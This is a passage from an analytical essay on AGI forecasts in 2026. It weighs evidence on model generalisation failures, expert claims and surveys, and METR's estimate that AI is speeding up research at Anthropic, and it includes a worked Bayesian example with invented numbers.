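The cut-off answers are the best candidate for a failure to combine known facts. Astra had presumably learned that a length limit can stop a model before it answers, and it had set the limit itself. It only needed to connect these facts with the empty results. If it explained the results correctly when asked about the limit, it could combine the facts but hadn't done so unprompted, much as Llama 3.3 seems able to ignore an irrelevant clause but often doesn't. If it still explained them incorrectly, that would be better evidence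 that it couldn't combine the facts.

Memory could affect performance on any long task, since a model may lose track of something it read or decided earlier. In a possible example from Mollick, Fable annotated poems with Auden's published comments, but confidently explained their rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had said about them. Repeating the request with the relevant comments in the prompt would show whether memory was the problem.

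Reusing existing ideas can work, as it did in the unit distance proof, but it is a fault when a task needs a new combination and the model offers a familiar one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this by asking models to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is demanding because the published technique had already succeeded, and many researchers' ideas never get that far. As with TranSGrid, the models may have struggled to find a useful combination rather than to predict what it would do.

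Relying on a first attempt is more puzzling, because the unit distance model tried many ideas. Arul Shankar, who read its reasoning, reports that it went quickly through a vast range of them before settling on the one that worked. Perhaps the model can find the gap in a failed proof, whereas a mediocre article has no single error to show that it needs another try. If so, better judgement would help more than a better ability to combine parts.

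The faults that Epoch's test found were mostly in choosing what to do and judging the result. This is weak evidence that combining familiar parts is no longer the main obstacle in this kind of work, and it doesn't show that models combine them reliably. The test was not designed to identify failures of systematic generalisation, and nobody outside the companies knows which combinations the models were trained on.

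### Has AGI arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the boldest claim about these models before the Riemann proof and Epoch's tests. At the September press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, he discussed whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI. Fried quotes his answer as "I think it might be about this model". The Australian computing society ACS quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted by Siegler.

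Marcus challenged the claim the same day. He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, but said its success on ARC's games was not proof of AGI. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also wanted to know whether it could make progress on any of the ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

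Epoch's October results support his prediction. Astra was one of the two leading models, but none of its work met the employee standard, and the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Eleven tasks at one research group can't show whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work, but the results are evidence that it falls short in this kind of work.

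Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Needing that help is weaker evidence against AGI than failing at ordinary office tasks. Very few people could have proved the hypothesis even with guidance, so a machine could need such help and still be as broadly capable as a person.

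## How should this evidence change forecasts of AGI?

The argument that AGI is far off because AI models fail on new combinations depends on four steps, each of which could be wrong.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The failure is real | The test is flawed, like the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution |
| It persists with scale | Larger networks with enough varied data learn the task, as in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments |
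| It matters to the definition of AGI in use | The definition asks only for economically valuable work, and training covers that work densely |
| No quick remedy exists | A change of settings makes a large difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC's games |

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Even if one step fails, AGI could still be far off for another reason, such as poor memory.

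*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum essay, argues that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years because language models have made no progress on six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. One of its examples is MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical human tester. The forecast period has years left, but the claim of no progress on generalisation was too strong.

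The essay's list also supports only the conclusion that AGI needs new ideas. It doesn't establish how long those ideas will take, and the essay offers only an admittedly vague intuition about that.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI needs a new idea. She gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years if it needs one, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is the average of the two, 40%.

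She then reads about a failure that is twice as likely if AGI needs a new idea as if it doesn't. Her odds that AGI needs one rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or a probability of two-thirds. Her forecast becomes 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 60%, or about 33%. The table shows how other evidence would change the original 40%.

| What she learns | Chance that AGI needs a new idea | AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| A failure twice as likely if AGI needs a new idea | 67% | 33% |
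| Two independent failures of that kind | 80% | 28% |
| A failure ten times as likely if AGI needs a new idea | 91% | 24% |
| A failure with a 95% chance if AGI needs a new idea and 90% if not | 51% | 39% |
| A success twice as likely if AGI needs no new idea | 33% | 47% |

Failures of small or old models belong in the fourth row. Almost everyone would expect a network from 2018 to have trouble with "jump twice", whether or not they think AGI needs a new idea. Several failures with the same cause, such as a quirk in a test's answer format, should count as one.

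A failure would have to be much more striking to be ten times as likely if AGI needs a new idea as if it doesn't. For example, a leading model might fail on combinations whose parts were common in its training data, even with written steps, tools and further training. None of the failures described so far meets all those conditions. Models quickly came to score well on ARC's second and third versions, which is evidence that AGI doesn't need a new idea, though practice on similar material weakens that evidence.

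Failures like these can't lower her forecast below 20%, because that is her estimate if AGI definitely needs a new idea. To go lower, she would need evidence about how long new ideas take. Her two conditional estimates also determine how much each result changes her forecast. If she had chosen 5% and 75%, she would still have started at 40%, but the first failure in the table would have lowered her forecast to 28%. With 35% and 45%, it would have lowered it only to 38%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what every experiment shows and still change their forecasts by very different amounts.

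### What researchers have said

Many researchers have doubted that scale would be enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a panel of 24 researchers review the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025. In the accompanying survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to van der Weij, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

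Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. In its chapter on robots and other AI with a body, AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% answered the questions on that topic, and warns of bias from self-selection. The answers on AGI could be biased in the same way.

The result also doesn't show that new combinations are the obstacle. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning. Planning and causal reasoning both involve combining known parts, but the others are different problems. The result doesn't imply a date either, since a respondent could dismiss scaling and still expect a new method within five years. No later survey seems to have repeated the question, so it is unclear how the 2026 results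 have changed opinions.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in November 2025. In the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models did so well on tests but had so little economic effect. Sutskever replied that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

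Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first. He accepted that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution has not had time to prepare them for either. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning than models do.

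Sutskever accepted the first two steps of the inference. He expected models 100 times larger to be different but not to transform everything. The third step holds if the goal is, as he saw it, a machine that can learn any job rather than one that already knows them all. But he was much less pessimistic about the fourth. He thought the gap could be closed, because people prove that better learning is possible, and said he had ideas that he couldn't discuss. He also pointed out that testing a new idea needn't take enormous computing power. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 graphics processors.

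His remarks are stronger evidence that something is missing than that AGI is far off. They concern learning from few examples and avoiding odd mistakes, a much broader set of abilities than handling new combinations. He also had a stake in the argument, since his company had raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

The AGI test from Hendrycks and colleagues, including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, roughly shows which abilities AI systems lacked in 2025. Each ability is worth up to ten points.

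| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, more than half of them (22) for the three kinds of memory and only three for on-the-spot reasoning. Two of those three were for working out rules from examples, and the third was for adapting to feedback, as in a task where a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and hears only whether each choice was right.

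The test has no separate score for new combinations. The closest task is a working-memory one in which the model adds 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverses the result. Both models got full marks for working memory in text, but such short tasks are easy. As Aguilera Briones points out, this definition measures coverage of many kinds of ability and doesn't require success in unfamiliar conditions. So GPT-5 may have lost few points for poor generalisation partly because few points depended on it.

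A very long prompt that contains everything relevant can mask a model's weak memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can lead to mistaken forecasts. In their view, a long prompt cannot replace memory in work that takes days or weeks. The notes that a 2026 harness stores may be a better substitute, but it is still open to question whether using them counts as having memory.

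The total score is also a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. It rose by 30 points in about two years, and at that rate it would reach 100 in about three more. But the score for storing memories was zero both times, so the trend can't be used to predict when that will improve. Hendrycks and colleagues said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

### How past predictions turned out

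In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2025) responded by predicting that there would be no AGI in 2025 and that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage that year. Both of Marcus's predictions were right, and Musk's was wrong by any ordinary reading.

Optimists were also wrong about office work. Early in 2025, the head of the software company Salesforce promised an imminent "digital labor revolution" by AI agents. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this didn't happen. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a property website.

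Marcus has a good forecasting record by his own count. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he finds that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true, and he predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged his seven main predictions for 2024 to be nearly all correct, with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception. That exception turned out to be important because o3 was an early example of the models that reason at length, which later did very well on ARC.

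Predicting that AGI won't arrive this year is also fairly safe. In the invented example, the chance of AGI within five years is 20% if it needs a new idea and 60% if it doesn't, which is about 4% and 17% a year. The chance of a year without AGI is therefore 96% in the first case and 83% in the second. One such year would lower the forecast for the next five years only from 40% to 39%. Marcus's correct predictions about 2025 are good evidence against Musk's timetable, but weak evidence that neural networks lack something essential.

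Chollet's record is harder to score, because his 2019 paper made no dated prediction about whether machines would solve ARC. When o3 did well on the first version, he called the result a "genuine breakthrough", according to a reader's comment on *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. He was evidently willing to change his mind. But ARC-AGI-3, a test of what AI is missing, lasted only six months before a model scored nearly 100%.

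People without a strong commitment to either side also find prediction difficult. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its own predictions from the previous year and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

At the end of 2025, pessimism about scaling was common. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) reported that unnamed researchers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, thought more data and computing no longer brought meaningful gains. Progress then sped up for at least one leading company, though scale doesn't seem to have been the main reason.

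### Faster research at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

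The main measurement, an average over many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

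Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the result went against some experts' expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

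Even if AGI needs a new idea, a model that generalises badly can help researchers find it. Researchers looking for a better way to train networks have to read papers, write code, run experiments and analyse the results. The model can do a lot of this work because most of it resembles examples in its training data.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much help researchers must be getting from AI.

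1. Better models come from better methods and from more computing. If better methods alone are responsible for doubling the overall pace, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
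3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That assumes nothing slower holds the research back. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of potential bottlenecks.

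Judgement could be such a bottleneck. Readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa considered a case where researchers spend half their time on things other than coding. If nothing can replace that half, instant coding would at most double their output. Similarly, if a new idea would take ten years to find, with five spent on experiments and five on deciding what to try, making the experiments ten times faster would cut the wait to five and a half years. Speeding them up further could never bring it below five.

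Models still seem weak at deciding what to try. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The tests included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some of the results. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

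Researchers often measure progress in "effective compute", which *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how much more computing the old methods would have needed to match a new model. If AGI requires something the old methods couldn't produce with any amount of computing, this measure can't show how close anyone is to finding it. METR's benchmark average has a similar limit, because it tracks abilities that models already have to some degree.

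The speed-up can still have a large effect on the invented forecast. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, five years of research at double speed equal ten at the old speed. The 20% chance then becomes 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the 60% chance becomes 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The table starts from the 33% forecast made after the first failure, which raised the chance that AGI needs a new idea to two-thirds.

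| Speed of research | AGI within five years if it needs a new idea | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 1.4 times | 27% | 72% | 42% |
| Twice | 36% | 84% | 52% |
| Twice, but AI can't help find the new idea | 20% | 84% | 41% |

In this example, a lasting speed-up of 1.4 times is enough to outweigh the failure, and doubling the speed raises the forecast well above the original 40%. These figures assume that the original estimates didn't already allow for help from AI, and that the speed-up at Anthropic applies to the whole field. They also depend on what AI can help with. The 11-point gap between the last two rows is larger than the seven points the forecaster took off for the failure.
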